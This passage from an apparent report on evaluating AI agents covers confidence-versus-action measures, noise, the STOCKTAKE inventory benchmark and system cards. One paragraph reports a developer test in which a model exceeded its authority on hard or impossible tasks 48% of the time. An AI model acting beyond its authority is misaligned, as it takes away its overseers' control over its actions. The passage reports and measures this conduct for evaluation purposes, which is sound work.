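The standard deviation of 0.10 is realistic, since the average was 0.097 across the 16 pairings of model and task that Yamin and colleagues tested. But it ranged from 0.040 for Llama 4 Scout on diabetes to 0.170 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on colic, so the company has to measure it for its own model and task.

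Pairs of repeated confidences for the same request can be used to estimate how often noise would make a fully consistent model appear inconsistent, without assuming a bell curve. If the model's decisions are about as noisy as its stated confidences, the estimate is the share of pairs that fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose that share is 20%. If the model's decisions conflict with its stated confidence 22% of the time, there is little sign of a gap. If they conflict 45% of the time, noise explains less than half of the conflicts.

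Averaging five confidence readings per case reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.045. In the example above, this lowers the mismatch rate only from 43% to 36%, because the decision is still a single noisy event. Also taking the majority of five repeated decisions lowers it to 26%. Comparing the average confidence with the majority decision is better for finding a consistent tendency to act against confidence. But a deployed agent decides each request once, so the company should also report the single-decision rate, which includes the erratic behaviour customers would see.

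Noise affects regret much less than it affects a count of mismatches. In the same example, normalised regret averages only about 0.035, because most of the conflicting confidences are close to 0.50. Noise does flatten the relationship between confidence and action. If underlying beliefs vary across cases with a standard deviation of 0.15, and readings have an error of 0.10, a straight-line slope will appear as

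0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²) = 0.69

times its true size. With the average of five readings, it is 0.92 times its true size.

Repeating a question can miss errors that are the same every time, such as a stated confidence that is always ten points too high. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends reworded prompts as well as exact repeats. It also warns that repeats are still needed at temperature zero, because small computational differences and unannounced model updates can still change the results. Testers also need to account for caching, because a provider that returns stored replies to repeated questions will make the model look more consistent than it is.

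### What to report, and what each measure misses

No single number answers all of the company's questions.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and discrimination at the decision point | Whether confidence is accurate in the real system | Whether the agent acts on it |
| Slope of action on confidence | How much more often the agent acts as its confidence rises | Whether it acts too often at every level |
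| Policy consistency | How often decisions fall on the right side of the threshold | How much the mismatches cost |
| Regret | The expected loss from decisions that conflict with stated confidence | Losses caused by inaccurate confidence |
| Rate of acting at low confidence | How often the agent goes ahead despite doubt | Unnecessary requests for help |
| Actual score | What the deployment gains or loses | Whether the beliefs or the decisions were at fault |

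The slope is more informative than the rank correlation Pal and colleagues used, because a rank correlation can be perfect even when the agent's behaviour barely changes with its confidence.

Policy consistency should be compared with the score of an agent that decides every request alone. Suppose an agent should pass on any request where its confidence is below 0.80, which is the case for 100 of 400 requests. It decides 60 of those 100 itself, along with 270 of the other 300, so 40 + 270 = 310 of its 400 decisions fit its confidence, or 77.5%. This is only slightly better than the 75% it would score by deciding every request alone. The rate of acting at low confidence shows the problem more clearly, because the agent decided 60% of the requests it should have passed on.

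That 60% comes from 100 requests, and its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%. A sample of several hundred requests may include too few at low confidence, where the rate matters most, for a precise estimate. The company can include a larger share of difficult requests than normal use would, as long as it gives them less weight when estimating the overall rate in normal use.

Repeated runs of the same request don't count as new cases. Five runs on each of 200 requests produce 1,000 decisions, but if the agent behaves the same way every time, they contain no more information about the range of requests than 200 would. A sound way to calculate a confidence interval is to resample whole requests, keeping each request's five runs together, and recalculate the measure each time. Treating the 1,000 decisions as independent could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

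Sorting models into types also hides uncertainty. Moving the cutoffs between Cacioli's groups by five percentage points changed the classification of nine or ten of the 20 models. A developer who picks a model because its group withdraws answers selectively may be relying on the choice of cutoffs, so the underlying rates and their intervals are safer to use.

Passing all of these checks and the sufficiency test wouldn't show that the model acts because of its stated confidence, because some feature of the request could influence both. This matters to the company when the requests change. If confidence and action had both depended on how neatly customers wrote their requests, the match between them wouldn't protect the company once careless but honest customers started using the system.

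### A fair reference for longer jobs

A threshold works for a refund because each request is a separate decision. In a job that runs for months, the value of an action depends on what the agent does later, so a stated probability no longer determines the best action. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compares the agent's results with those of a program that receives the same information.

The agent manages an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week, holding a unit costs $1 a week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six conditions affect these costs, including demand, port congestion and closures of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only symptoms of these conditions on a dashboard, such as how long ships wait for a berth, and must explain in writing with each order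 what it thinks is happening.

The agent's actions can't change the hidden conditions, so any two policies can face exactly the same sequence of shocks. Deb and Krishnan run two reference policies on each sequence:

- The floor ignores all the symptoms and orders enough each week to bring its stock, including units in transit, up to a fixed level. With average demand of 20 a week, a standard deviation of 4 and four weeks to cover, that level is 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 93 units.
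- The upper reference keeps a probability for every state of each hidden condition and updates it each week from the dashboard. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the one with the lowest average cost.

The skill score places the agent between them:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − upper reference's cost).

In one sequence, costs were $9,101 for the floor, $6,932 for the upper reference and $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 of the possible $2,169, a skill of 0.26. If the upper reference had access to the hidden conditions, part of the remaining $1,607 would be due to information that the agent never had.

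They take two further measures from the written explanations, which a separate model reads to identify the problems they name. Detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and its first mention. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks with a correctly named problem in which the agent still ran short of stock. Four models each completed 50 sequences in runs that finished in July 2026:

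| Model | Problems detected | Average detection lag, weeks | Skill score | Ran short after naming a problem | Ran short with an unnamed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models detected problems about equally well, but their costs differed greatly. Grok and DeepSeek named problems fastest but did worse on average than the floor, a baseline that doesn't use symptoms.

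The knowing-doing rate would be a poor way to choose between these models. Grok had the lowest rate but a negative skill score, because an agent can avoid shortages by overspending on protection. In one sequence, DeepSeek responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight prices, flying in stock and ordering 80 more units when 117 were already on their way. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake during port congestion. It stopped ordering by sea because it counted units stuck behind the blocked port as available stock, and it finished with four weeks of empty shelves.

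All four models also ran short more often in weeks when they had named the problem than in weeks when they had missed it. Deb and Krishnan attribute this to severity, because the worst problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. Comparing the agent's shortages with those of the upper reference in the same weeks would show how many the agent could have avoided.

Deb and Krishnan's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the models failed mainly at acting, rather than at working out the hidden conditions. As the paper acknowledges, the upper reference uses the exact probability that each condition will start, continue or end, while the agents receive only a description in words. An agent may correctly name port congestion but wrongly predict that it will clear next week, which could make delaying an order a sensible choice. The detection figures are also too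 favorable because they don't count false alarms in calm weeks, so an agent that named all six problems every week would be scored as detecting every one with no delay.

One way to separate the two failures is to ask the agent for probabilities each week and give them to the upper reference's planner. In the $8,539 sequence, Claude's costs were $1,607 higher than the upper reference's. Suppose the planner's costs had been $7,400 using Claude's probabilities. Then $1,139 of the difference would come from Claude choosing worse actions than the planner did with the same beliefs, and $468 from Claude's less accurate beliefs. The probabilities would have to come from a copy of the context, as in the protocol above, so that asking for them did not change the orders.

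Few companies could build an exact reference for their own work, because they don't know the true probabilities behind it, but they can still use parts of the design. A simple rule that ignores the agent's judgement sets a minimum standard for the agent's performance. Staff who see only the agent's information can provide a fairer comparison than reviewers who know how each case turned out.

### System cards and official guidance

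A company choosing a model will probably start with the system card, where the developer reports its tests of a new model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's review of nine model families suggests that the company may not find a calibration figure there or in the developer's other public reports. If the word "calibration" does appear, it may have another meaning. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better "timing and calibration" in how the model engages with potentially harmful requests, which refers to when the model raises a concern, not how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

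Some published tests measure actions directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. This is the right kind of evidence for an agent that must stop by itself. But the rate alone can't show whether Sol misjudged its authority or recognised the limit and ignored it, which would need different remedies.

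A result of zero also needs a confidence interval. If a model exceeds its authority in none of n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 trials. This bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

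Official rules and guidance are more general. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must include the relevant accuracy metrics. The refund company could not learn from accuracy alone whether an agent asks for help when it is unsure. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for measuring performance under conditions similar to those of deployment. For stated confidence, this would mean collecting it when the agent makes a decision as well as on isolated questions.

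The most useful thing a company can request from a supplier is a record of each test case that gives the stated confidence, the action, the outcome, the penalty in the prompt and the model version. With these records, the company can recalculate regret and policy consistency for a threshold of 0.80 and count the cases near it. It can't calculate either measure from an overall expected calibration error (ECE).
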